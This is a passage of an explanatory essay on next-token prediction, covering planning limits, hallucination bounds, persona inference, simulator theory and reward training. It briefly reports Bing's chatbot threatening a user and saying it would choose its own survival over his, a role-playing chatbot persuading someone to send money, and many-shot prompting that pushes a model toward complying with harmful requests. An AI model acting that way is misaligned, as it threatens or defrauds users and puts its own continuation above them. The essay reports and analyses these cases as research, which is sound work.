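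The proof uses a technique called boosting, which improves a model by correcting a known fault in it. Suppose a distinguisher has an advantage of 0.2 because it flags 30 percent of the model's continuations and 10 percent of the real ones. A new model can multiply the probability of every flagged continuation by e^(−0.2), or about 0.82, and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. It then produces flagged continuations about 26 percent of the time. Cao and Vempala prove that such a correction, applied to successive blocks of k tokens, lowers the loss per token by at least the square of the advantage, divided by 4k. With an advantage of 0.2 and k = 10, the loss falls by at least 0.001 per token.

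They also show that a slightly larger network can carry out the correction. If a distinguisher with an advantage above ε exists, the best network of the slightly larger size therefore has a loss at least ε²/4k lower. So if the best loss falls by less than that, no such distinguisher exists. The loss starts at a finite value and can't go below zero, so it can fall by that much only a limited number of times. If a size is picked at random from a long enough list, the next size up will therefore usually improve the loss by less than that. Minimizing the loss at such a size rules out every distinguisher with an advantage above ε, even if nobody knows what the distinguishers check.

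If the training text consists of correct derivations and a small network can check them, the model with the lowest loss will write derivations of up to k tokens that pass the check almost every time, which an n-gram model can't do with word counts. This is a strong argument against the idea that next-token training can only teach which words go together.

The theorem's assumptions are far from practice, though. It covers recurrent networks, not transformers. It assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss on the full distribution of text, while developers run gradient descent on a finite sample. The proof also allows the network an enormous running time, because each correction runs through all possible continuations of k tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens with k = 10 gives 10^50 continuations. Because the distinguisher always starts from real text, the guarantee covers only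 the next k tokens the model writes, not later text that it continues from its own output.

Some of the running time seems unavoidable. Cao and Vempala return to texts that give a number followed by its prime factors. A program that can plan the whole text can write it quickly by picking the primes first, but a model that writes from left to right has to factor the number. Under a standard assumption of cryptography, no efficient model can do this once the numbers are large enough. The result is also about matching the training text, so it doesn't show that a model can surpass the people who wrote that text.

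### Errors that build up

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that mistakes accumulate in long outputs. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives his argument as a formula: if each token has a probability e of being wrong, the probability that all n tokens in a text are correct is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1 percent, that probability is 0.37 for 100 tokens and 0.13 for 200.

The arithmetic is right, but it depends on errors being independent and permanent. Suppose instead that a model gets every token wrong in one text out of a hundred and every token right in the rest. Its error rate per token is still 1 percent, but 99 percent of its texts have no errors. Evidence suggests that real errors cluster to some degree. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that models were more accurate on the last digit of an answer when the earlier digits in the context were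 correct. One explanation it offers is that a model's internal state represents the text so far as wrong, and the model then continues it as a text with mistakes.

When errors cluster, more texts are flawless for a given average error rate, but the first mistake does more harm. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with a simple model in which each earlier error raises the chance of another. If the first step fails 0.1 percent of the time and the effect of earlier errors is set at 0.01, the hundredth step fails about 0.27 percent of the time. The paper offers the model as an intuition and doesn't fit it to data, so these values are only illustrative.

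Correction makes a larger difference. If a model corrects nine out of ten errors, an error rate of 1 percent falls to 0.1 percent, and the chance that a 100-token text is sound rises from 0.37 to 0.90. Many deviations are also harmless, such as an odd variable name in a program that still runs. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still predicts that early errors will lead to later ones, but it counts an output as acceptable if it is close enough to a reference, which for code can mean that it fails few enough tests.

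LeCun's formula is therefore best read as a requirement. A 10,000-token program has at least an even chance of working only if uncorrected fatal errors occur in no more than about 0.007 percent of its tokens. That is demanding, but the formula gives no reason to think a predictor can't achieve it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that the argument also makes an assumption in the model's favor, that it predicts each token well as long as everything before it is correct. If that is true, a second program can check the output, go back to the last correct step and try again. They are more worried that training might fail to produce a good next-token predictor in the first place.

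### A task that next-token training fails

To show that this can happen, Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a path-finding task. Several paths of equal length lead from a central node, like the arms of a star. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, then names the center and the node at the end of one arm. The model must write the nodes in order from the center to that end. The task is easy for anyone who starts at the end and follows the connections back to the center.

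Training uses teacher forcing, meaning the model predicts each node with the correct path so far in its context. Once the path has left the center, only one connection leads onward from the latest node, so the model can look up the next node without using the goal. It learns this shortcut quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's involuntary cues.

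The shortcut fails only at the first node after the center, where the model has to choose an arm. Once the model has learned the shortcut, the later nodes no longer help it learn the correct method, and the first node alone provides little useful training signal. Suppose the correct method chains five operations, and the network has ten candidates for each, which makes 100,000 combinations. Getting four operations right is no better than getting none right, so training can't build on partial success.

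The experiments matched this account. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers, including a version of GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text, and Mamba networks, which have a different design. With 200,000 examples, the models fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than chance, finding the right path about half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. When given a random first node, they nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Training on the same paths written backward greatly improved the results, and even models trained from scratch could then solve the task. Forward training had therefore failed to find a solution that the networks could represent.

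Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories, since an author may have to settle the backstory before writing the opening conflict. A model could learn to use a backstory it has already read to resolve the conflict, without learning to plan a backstory itself. They did not test this, and a novel contains many more clues to its plan than a list of random connections does.

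In a later experiment, next-token training succeeded even on massive graphs when the model memorized the connections instead of reading them in the prompt. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, used one very large star for all examples. They trained the model to memorize the star's connections, trained it on the full paths to some of the ends, and tested it on others. The model had arranged its vectors for the nodes so that nodes on the same arm were close together, even if they had never appeared next to each other in training. It could then choose an arm with a single comparison instead of a chain of lookups. The original failure therefore depends on how the model receives the information, and next-token training doesn't make planning impossible in general.

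### Predicting several tokens at once

Changing the training target can also prevent the failure. In multi-token prediction, the model predicts the next several tokens from each position, without seeing the ones in between. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that training a model to predict two tokens ahead raised its accuracy from 50 to 100 percent on stars with two arms of five nodes. On a standard logic problem, finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10 percent with next-token training to 87 percent with seven tokens. On Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, accuracy rose only from 60 to 65 percent.

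These models used their extra predictions only in training and still wrote one token at a time. Huang and colleagues proved why the method works on small stars in a simplified transformer with two layers. To predict the token after next, the first layer has to attend to the goal. The second layer can then find the node that leads to it, so the model learns to work backward from the goal.

Diffusion models go further and give up the left-to-right order. The common masked version starts with a row of blanks, predicts all of them together, fills in one or more, and repeats. In *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models*, He, Welleck and Fried (2026) compared small diffusion models with small left-to-right models on puzzles. The table shows the percentage they solved. Zebra puzzles ask the solver to match people with attributes from a list of clues.

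| Method | Sudoku | Zebra | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right, next-token training | 5.5 | 54.7 | 2.6 |
| Left to right, multi-token training | 53.6 | 68.8 | 8.6 |
| Diffusion, blanks filled in random order | 12.1 | 26.6 | 17.9 |
| Diffusion, surest blank filled first | 80.2 | 96.9 | 27.3 |

Multi-token training closed much of the gap on Sudoku. He and colleagues conclude that diffusion is "not inherently superior" and that its lead comes mostly from filling in the easiest blank first, as people do with a Sudoku. Countdown fits this conclusion less well, since diffusion beat both left-to-right models even when it filled in the blanks in random order. The multi-token gains came from the training target and not just from extra computation. When the researchers gave a model the same extra positions but scored only the next token, its results got worse as they added more positions.

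In *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025) survey multi-token prediction, diffusion, models that write a plan before the text, models that reason in vectors instead of words, and architectures other than the transformer. They blame next-token prediction for many weaknesses of language models, including poor planning and accumulating errors. But their alternatives include Mamba, which failed the star task when Bachmann and Nagarajan trained it on next tokens, and a new architecture doesn't help if the training target causes the problem.

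The evidence for a planning problem comes mainly from small models trained on puzzles, while large models learn from far more varied text. DeepSeek-V3, a leading large Chinese model from late 2024, also used multi-token prediction in training.

### Facts that appear only once

Some errors would remain even if training worked perfectly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues study hallucinations, or plausible but false statements. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

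Their explanation starts with calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days for which she predicts a 70 percent chance of rain. Training to reduce loss pushes a base model toward a similar property. If its probabilities for some group of statements are too high overall, scaling them down would reduce the loss, so training tends to do that.

The training text may never mention a particular person's birthday. The model has still learned that a sentence beginning with a name and "was born on" continues with a date, so it gives dates a high probability. Nothing in its training favors one date over another, so it spreads that probability over 365 days, and whichever date it draws is almost certainly wrong. It could avoid the error by writing "I don't know", but if people rarely write that in such places, giving those words a high probability would raise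 its loss.

To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the facts in a sample occur only once, there are probably many more that the sample missed. The share of facts seen exactly once estimates the probability that the next fact will be new. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The precise bound is

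error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

where W is the number of wrong answers to each question and N is the number of training examples. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99 percent. For birthdays, W is 364. With 100 million examples and 20 percent of them seen once, a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18 percent of the time.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which didn't cover prompts or answers like "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) restates that version as a rule that a calibrated model hallucinates about as often as facts missing from the training text come up.

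These errors come from matching the distribution of the text, not from predicting one token at a time, so a model that produced whole documents at once would make them too. Kalai and colleagues point out, in a passage headed "Not merely autocomplete", that human speakers also produce one word at a time. The theorem also doesn't limit reasoning, because a superintelligent system couldn't work out a stranger's birthday any better than GPT-3 could. It could, however, say that it didn't know.

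Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program with a database and a calculator that answers "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates, though it isn't calibrated in their sense. They blame the persistence of hallucinations in chat models partly on how developers test them. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model that guesses scores higher than an otherwise equal model that doesn't. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is, say, 90 percent sure. It would earn one point for a correct answer, get nothing for "I don't know", and lose nine points for a wrong answer, so guessing would raise its expected score only if it was more than 90 percent sure.

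### Writing out the steps

Kalai and colleagues also describe errors that missing facts don't explain. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", though the correct answer is one. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", and had to answer without writing out any steps. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason at length before answering, spelled the word out letter by letter and counted correctly.

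Writing out intermediate steps helps because a transformer does a fixed amount of sequential computation for each token. GPT-3 uses each of its 96 layers once per token, whether it is finishing a nursery rhyme or a difficult sum, and even if the author may have spent an hour on the line it is predicting. Each token the model writes becomes part of its context, so the computation for later tokens can build on it. If the model writes 100 tokens of working before the answer, the computation can pass through more than 9,600 layers in sequence, with no change to the parameters.

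Suppose a model has to decide whether a string of 10,000 binary digits contains an odd number of ones. If it writes "odd" or "even" after each digit, every step needs only the previous word and one new digit. A longer string then adds steps without making any of them harder.

Bachmann and Nagarajan cite proofs by Merrill and Sabharwal and by Feng and colleagues that transformers can compute more if they write intermediate steps. Cao and Vempala cite a result by Malach that next-token predictors can approximate any function a computer can calculate efficiently. These results rule out the most general form of the claim that next-token prediction is limited, that a system choosing one token at a time can't carry out a long calculation.

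Written steps can also make a method easier to learn. In the star task, the model had to find the right combination of five operations among 100,000. If the training text shows the result of each operation, the model can learn them separately, with ten candidates for each, or 50 in all. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that their negative result is consistent with this, because their examples showed no steps before the first node. A model that first wrote the path backward could then reverse it to give the answer.

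The proofs show that suitable parameters exist, or that a model can learn them from examples that include the right steps. Ordinary text often leaves those steps out, which is one reason developers also train models with rewards for correct results. Some problems remain unmanageable even with written steps, such as factoring the product of two large enough primes, which by any known method would take more steps than a model could ever write.

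## How a text predictor comes to speak as one character

A base model continues a question instead of answering it. Kelsey Piper showed this in The Argument with examples from the base version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", the model continued with "and the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year", as if the words came from the middle of a political history. (No American president had resigned by 1880.) When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", it produced a rambling story about a Mrs. Taylor who buried an old question among old documents. When she asked for something racist, it produced a rant about how people use the word "racist".

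GPT-2's outputs were continuations of Piper's prompts, not failed attempts to answer them. As she says, the text that follows a question on the internet is usually not the answer, and a fragment with no capital letter or question mark could come from almost anywhere. Larger base models do answer questions when the preceding text makes an answer the likely continuation. Piper concludes that base models are nothing like current chat models, but GPT-2 is a very weak predictor, as she admits, and her prompts gave no sign that an answer should come next.

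### Examples in the prompt

Brown and colleagues studied this by giving GPT-3 each task in three ways: with only an instruction, with one worked example, and with as many examples as would fit in the context, usually 10 to 100. The parameters stayed the same, so any improvement had to come from the text in the prompt. In one task, they put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word. GPT-3 received "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n =" and had to write "succession". The table shows the percentage of correct answers on this task and two others.

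| Task | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing inserted characters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Trivia questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Restoring reversed words | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

These scores are dated, but the differences between the rows still show that the effect of examples depends on the task. Examples of other trivia questions could show GPT-3 what sort of reply to give but not the answer to a new question, and they added just 7 points. Examples greatly improved its score on removing inserted characters but barely changed its score on reversed words, so a prompt can't supply every ability that a model lacks. Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 learned the character tasks from the examples, since such strings are unlikely to occur in ordinary text. They left open whether models in general learn new tasks from the prompt or recognize tasks they met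 in training.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that when the model was given the first sentence of a news story, it often continued as though the sentence were a tweet and added invented replies. Putting three earlier news articles in the prompt solved this. A predictor has to infer what kind of document it is continuing, including who is writing it.

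### Inferring the speaker

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can have a single persona, as long as the persona and the situation together predict what they write. Because personas are stable, a model that infers the speaker from the opening of a text can predict the rest better.

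Probability theory gives this inference an exact form. If a text could come from any of several speakers, then

P(next token | text) = Σ P(speaker | text) × P(next token | text, speaker)

where the sum runs over the possible speakers. Each speaker has their own probability for the next token, and the formula weights it by the probability that this speaker is the one writing. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe base models with essentially the same formula, though they count a person in a different mood or with different goals as a different speaker.

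The weight on each possible speaker changes as the text grows. Suppose 10 percent of the people who answer questions on a forum are polite and 90 percent are brusque. A reply opens with "Happy to help", which has a probability of 0.5 for a polite speaker and 0.02 for a brusque one. Multiplying each by the speaker's starting weight gives 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. The polite speaker's share is now 0.05 / 0.068, or about 0.74. If the next phrase has a probability of 0.4 for the polite speaker and 0.01 for the brusque one, the same calculation raises the polite speaker's share to about 0.99.

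The first phrase also makes the second more likely. The second phrase would have had a probability of about 0.05 (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.01) at the start of the reply, but it has a probability of about 0.30 after "Happy to help".

A phrase the program draws from the model's probabilities is as much evidence about the speaker as the user's words are. The model gives "Happy to help" a probability of only about 7 percent, but if the program draws it, a polite continuation becomes likely, and each further polite phrase makes the next one likelier still. In this idealized case, and at a temperature of 1, writing token by token produces exactly the same mix of replies as choosing a speaker at random and letting that speaker write the whole reply. A reply can therefore stay in character even though the program chooses one token at a time and nothing chooses the character in advance.

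A short description of a person can fit many different people. Kang and colleagues point out that if a prompt gives only a few traits, two runs may add traits that contradict each other. They don't count this as an error, because each run has narrowed the description to a different person. They recommend putting a long life story in the prompt to get the same person every time.

All this describes how a model behaves, not necessarily how it works inside. *R²A* (2026), which uses a similar formula, calls it a "functional decomposition" and doesn't assume that a network has one part for choosing a persona and another for acting it out. One can write almost any set of probabilities as a mixture, so the formula is not evidence that a network stores a list of speakers. It is useful only if a few traits, inferred from a short passage, predict many things about the rest of the text.

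*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tested the idea on an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author. The first believed one set of statements, the second believed another, and the third believed both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles that were not labeled by author type. Of the articles it then generated, 31 percent were consistent with the first type, 33 percent with the second, and 36 percent only with the third. A simple formula applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author type with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas started the network in the average state for the first type, it wrote what that type believed 89 percent of the time. In this case, the network represented the type of author, and that representation affected what it wrote.

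The inference was easy in the imaginary encyclopedia because its articles differed only in their authors' beliefs. Real text is much less tidy. Andreas quotes a passage from a GPT-3 model with some instruction training. Its narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, yet she had always made it for them in childhood. No author with consistent beliefs would write that. But the same model could distinguish a character's beliefs from the facts. When the prompt described a character named Pat as a physicist, Pat predicted that a bowling ball and a leaf would fall at the same rate in a vacuum. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, Pat expected the ball to land first, and the narrator explained the mistake.

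Newer models keep assigned characters fairly distinct over large amounts of text. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) used 145,090 posts and comments that language models had written under assigned personas. A classifier identified the right persona out of 43 for 32.6 percent of the texts, compared with 2.3 percent expected from random guessing. Subject matter may explain some of this accuracy, since a persona with a certain job or hobby tends to write about it.

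### A transcript with an assistant in it

The simplest way to get a chatbot out of a base model is to write the beginning of a document in which a helpful assistant is one of the speakers. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, did this at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations, 4,600 words in all, between a human and an AI assistant that was always polite, helpful and accurate, and labeled each turn with its speaker. To get a reply to a user, they added the user's message at the end as a new human turn, followed by the assistant's label, and the model continued the text.

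A base model wouldn't stop on its own at the end of the assistant's reply. Such a transcript usually continues with another line from the human, so the model would make one up. The program running the model therefore ends the reply as soon as the model produces the label for the human's turn, then waits for the real user. It also hides the labels, so the user sees what looks like an ordinary chat.

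The prompt affected more than the format of the models' text. None of its 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet the models often avoided harmful behavior. The prompt also made their text less toxic, and when the text to be continued was toxic, this effect grew with model size. Both results would make sense if the models inferred the assistant's character from the conversations, because someone who is considerate in 14 conversations is unlikely to help build a bomb in the next. A prompt with only one conversation seemed to work less well, which also fits this explanation, since one conversation gives less evidence about character.

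Askell and colleagues got a rudimentary assistant by prompting a large base model, without changing its parameters. This matters for the dispute between Piper and her reader about where the abilities of chat models come from, because it means the base model must already have much of what it needs to follow instructions. But they didn't expect prompting to be enough. They wanted an assistant that was honest about its own abilities, and a model that imitates honest-sounding people might still imply that it could book a flight.

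A long prompt also takes up space in the context and requires extra computation for every reply. Askell and colleagues therefore trained a copy of the model to give, without the prompt, the probabilities that the original gave with it. This differs from training the model on the prompt as one more document. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 gives a very high probability to 64. A model trained on that list doesn't give 64 a high probability at the start of a new text, although it will continue the count if the text begins that way. Similarly, training on the 14 conversations would teach the model that such transcripts exist, while copying the probabilities teaches it to behave as if it were already in the middle of one. Workers who compared the two versions preferred the one with the actual prompt only about 53 percent of the time, which showed that most of the character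 had moved into the parameters.

### Simulators and role play

Andreas denies that his network was itself an agent with something to communicate, because its beliefs changed from one article to the next. He allows that a language model can have beliefs and goals in a particular context, but only in the modest sense that a robot's planning software has them. He adds that the model doesn't start out committed to any beliefs. If it is writing a sentence about what rutabagas are and the program happens to draw the word "sentient", the text now has an author who believes rutabagas are sentient. Good predictions from then on have to fit whatever else such a person would believe.

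In "Simulators", a forum post from the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus compared the network to the laws of physics and the characters to things that obey them. Physics governs both players in a chess match without favoring either, and a model can likewise write both a villain and the detective who catches him. Janus also rejected the idea that the model is an actor that wants to play roles. An agent that cared about predicting text would have a reason to steer toward text that is easy to predict, but base training scores only predictions of existing text, so it doesn't reward steering.

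*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) builds on janus's idea. It compares a chatbot to an improvisational actor, who develops a part during the performance instead of studying it beforehand. More precisely, it describes the system as maintaining a "superposition" of characters, meaning a probability distribution over all the characters that fit the text so far, and each new line rules some of them out.

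Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't settle on one the way a person would. It gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and at the end it names an object that fits them all. The user can check this by regenerating the final answer, which will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues note that this is easy to fix by having the model write down an object in a hidden note at the start. The note becomes part of the text, so later answers have to fit it. The lack of commitment therefore comes from what is in the context and isn't a permanent limit of text predictors.

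A user can change the character by talking to it, because the conversation is evidence about what the character is like. Microsoft added a version of GPT-4 to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and within weeks the chatbot had threatened one user and declared its love for another. It told a third that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it "would probably choose my own". Shanahan and colleagues attribute this to the stories in the training text, which include many rejected lovers and machines that turn on people to save themselves. Once a conversation starts to resemble one of those stories, the likely continuation is text that follows the same story.

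"Role Play with Large Language Models" also uses role play to distinguish kinds of false statements. A model whose training text ends before the 2022 World Cup may say that France are the champions, because a knowledgeable person would have said so in 2018. It will give the same answer each time it is asked, whereas a model that is making something up will vary its answer, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday. A model playing a dishonest car dealer will adjust its lies to what each buyer knows, so an investigator can expose it by posing as different buyers.

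Shanahan and colleagues go further than Andreas on whether there is anyone behind the characters. They hold that the simulator has no beliefs, goals or agency of its own, that it is "role-play all the way down", and that there is "no-one at home". Their account explains why a chatbot's plea for its life is weak evidence of a self. The training text is full of characters who fear death, so a good predictor would produce such a plea whether or not it had anything to lose. But the weakness of this evidence doesn't show that there is no self, and they treat the absence of any conscious entity as obvious instead of arguing for it. They also limit their claims to base models. After training with human feedback, they write, the distinction between the simulator and its characters "may start to break down". They also warn that a role-played action can do real harm. If a chatbot with access to email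 persuades someone to send money, the victim loses the money even if the chatbot was only playing a part.

### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic extended this line of thought to post-trained systems, though they said the general idea wasn't new. They proposed that training on text teaches a language model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. In this model, which they called the persona selection model, a chatbot user is mainly interacting with the Assistant persona.

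The Assistant is thus distinct from the model that writes its lines. Anthropic's example is a story by a Claude base model in which Linda wants a job reference from her former colleague David, not knowing that he is after the same job. David gives her a lukewarm reference. Readers can sensibly discuss what David wanted and what Linda didn't know, and the model has to keep track of both to continue the story well, but this doesn't mean that the model itself wants the job. Anthropic also points out that people discuss Hamlet's psychology although he isn't real. Anthropic therefore considers it reasonable to talk about the Assistant's goals and beliefs, and leaves open whether the model has any.

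The longer version of the post, Anthropic writes, treats post-training as evidence about the Assistant.

Before post-training, the model assigns probabilities to different versions of the Assistant, including helpful, rude and manipulative ones. Training on a reply raises the probability of the versions that would have given that reply and lowers the probability of the others. This is the same calculation as in the forum example, but the result is stored in the parameters, so it carries over to every later conversation.

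Suppose the model in the forum example were a mixture of the two speakers, with a softmax converting a score for each speaker into its starting weight. Training the model on a reply that opens with "Happy to help" would raise the polite speaker's score in proportion to 0.74 − 0.10, the speaker's probability after the phrase minus its probability before. But training could also reduce the loss by making the brusque speaker more likely to say "Happy to help", which would produce a brusque character with one polite phrase. The persona selection model implies that much of post-training works in the first way. The two kinds of change would lead to different behavior in situations the training didn't cover, and researchers have tested this by training models on narrow tasks and looking for wider changes in character.

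Anthropic's persona selection model also allows for post-training to teach new skills, such as the format for calling a software tool, which no character in the original text would know. The Assistant can vary between conversations, because the context still shifts the probabilities. For instance, if a prompt contains a great many examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests, the model may treat them as overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with everything. The model can also play the Assistant badly, or stop playing it and continue the text as a base model would.

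Kang and colleagues provide some evidence that post-training narrows the range of speakers. They compared seven open models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, before and after instruction training. The base models predicted what people wrote in conversations about as well as they predicted their own text. The instruction-trained versions predicted their own text very well and human text much less well. A single settled character would have this effect, but so would a habit of using stock phrases.

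The Assistant may differ from other personas in more than its probability. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) cites earlier findings that some post-trained models can recognize their own writing, while base models can't. It interprets this as the models recognizing the Assistant, which would mean that such a model's self, if it has one, is the character that post-training shaped. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that an Assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may inherit values that nobody chose for it.

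Anthropic describes two opposing views of what, if anything, is behind the Assistant. In the first, the model is like an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask for reasons of its own. In the second, the model is more like an operating system running a simulation that contains the Assistant, and it has no aims beyond simulating the Assistant accurately. Janus argues that there is no actor behind the roles a model plays. This supports the second view for base models, but the argument depends on the fact that base training never rewards a model for the effects of its own text. Post-training often does, and Anthropic notes that the scale of post-training grew substantially during 2025.

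## What training with rewards changes

A language model that predicted human text perfectly would still give poor advice. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model of text has to reflect how common the belief is, but developers don't want it to repeat the misconception in half of its answers to questions about the subject. They therefore need information about which continuations are good, not just which are common. They get it from replies that people write as training examples, from people's preferences between replies, and from programs that check answers.

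### Imitation and human preferences

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used written replies and human preferences to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good replies to prompts. They wrote most of the prompts themselves, and the rest came from OpenAI's users. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 of these examples. This stage, known as instruction tuning, still trains the model to predict the next token, but on text chosen to show it how to reply.

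Even so, better predictions no longer meant better replies. After one pass through the examples, further training made the model worse at predicting replies it hadn't seen, a sign that it was memorizing. The team still trained it for 16 passes because the extra training improved people's ratings of what it wrote.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's replies to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 comparisons between pairs. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer produces one number for a whole reply instead of a score for every token. Training adjusts the numbers to fit the formula

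P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If response A's reward is 1 higher than response B's, the predicted probability that people prefer A is 0.73, and if it is 3 higher, 0.95. So the reward model is also a predictor, but it predicts people's choices instead of their words. Its predictions can't be very exact, since the contractors agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time.

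In the last stage, the model wrote replies to about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored each reply. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, without using any human-written text as the correct answer.

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's output to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. They also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. The small model is unlikely to have known more, so these preferences mostly reflect whether a model did what the user asked. More than 96 percent of InstructGPT's tuning data was in English, but it also followed some instructions in other languages, so it had learned something more general than a set of replies.

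The training also made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, until the team mixed ordinary next-token prediction back into the reward stage. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* gives a later example from GPT-4, whose base version scored 90 percent on a microeconomics exam while the version trained on human feedback scored 77 percent. Across a wide range of tests, though, the two versions did about equally well.

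### The objective and its solution

A model trained only to maximize reward would lose its variety. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best strategy is to write the single highest-scoring text every time, and that this holds even if the reward captures people's wishes perfectly. A learned reward is also reliable only for text similar to what people have judged. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

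objective = expected reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The divergence is measured as before, with texts drawn from the tuned model. The penalty weight β sets how much reward is needed to offset a given departure from the starting model. In the simplest case the starting model is the base model, but for InstructGPT it was the model already trained on the contractors' replies.

This objective has an exact solution:

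tuned probability = starting probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model answers a question with a common misconception 90 percent of the time and correctly 10 percent of the time. The misconception earns a reward of 0 and the correct answer earns 1, and β is 0.25. The formula multiplies 0.9 by e^0, which is 1, and 0.1 by e^4, which is 54.6. The results are 0.9 and 5.46, so after rescaling the misconception has a probability of 0.14 and the correct answer 0.86.

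The new probabilities are a compromise that scores higher on the objective than either extreme. They have an expected reward of 0.86 and a penalty of 0.40, for a total of 0.46. A model that always gave the correct answer would have a reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.58, for a total of 0.42. The unchanged model would score 0.10.

Korbak and colleagues observe that the formula has the form of an inference from evidence, like the one that identified the polite speaker on the forum. The starting model supplies the initial probabilities, and the reward acts as the evidence. They conclude that this kind of training is better understood as updating a probability distribution than as the pursuit of reward. A program could get the same mix of answers without this training by drawing replies from the starting model and keeping every correct one and one in 55 of the others. However, the formula describes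 the ideal end point, and real training may stop short of it or miss it.

The formula can also be used to calculate the difference in reward from the starting and tuned probabilities. In the example, the difference is 0.25 × (ln(0.86 / 0.1) − ln(0.14 / 0.9)) ≈ 1. Rafailov and colleagues used this to avoid needing a separate reward model. They treated the language model's own probabilities as implied rewards, and adjusted the probabilities until these rewards predicted which of two replies people preferred. With models of up to 6 billion parameters, this worked at least as well as the longer procedure.

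A reward for a whole reply also changes the probability of each token in it. In the ideal solution, a token's probability is its starting probability times the average of e^(reward / β) over the replies the starting model might write after that token, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model starts 90 percent of its replies to a math problem with a bare answer, and 20 percent of those replies are right. It starts the other 10 percent with some working, and 80 percent of those are right. With the same rewards and β as before, the average factor is 11.7 after the bare answer and 43.9 after the working. The probability of starting with some working rises from 10 to 29 percent, although the working itself was not rewarded.

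### What remains of prediction

In the misconception example, people still write the misconception 90 percent of the time after the model is tuned. On their text, the starting model has an expected loss of 0.33, the lowest possible, and the tuned model has an expected loss of 1.78. The tuned model predicts what people write much less accurately because it has become better at answering the question.

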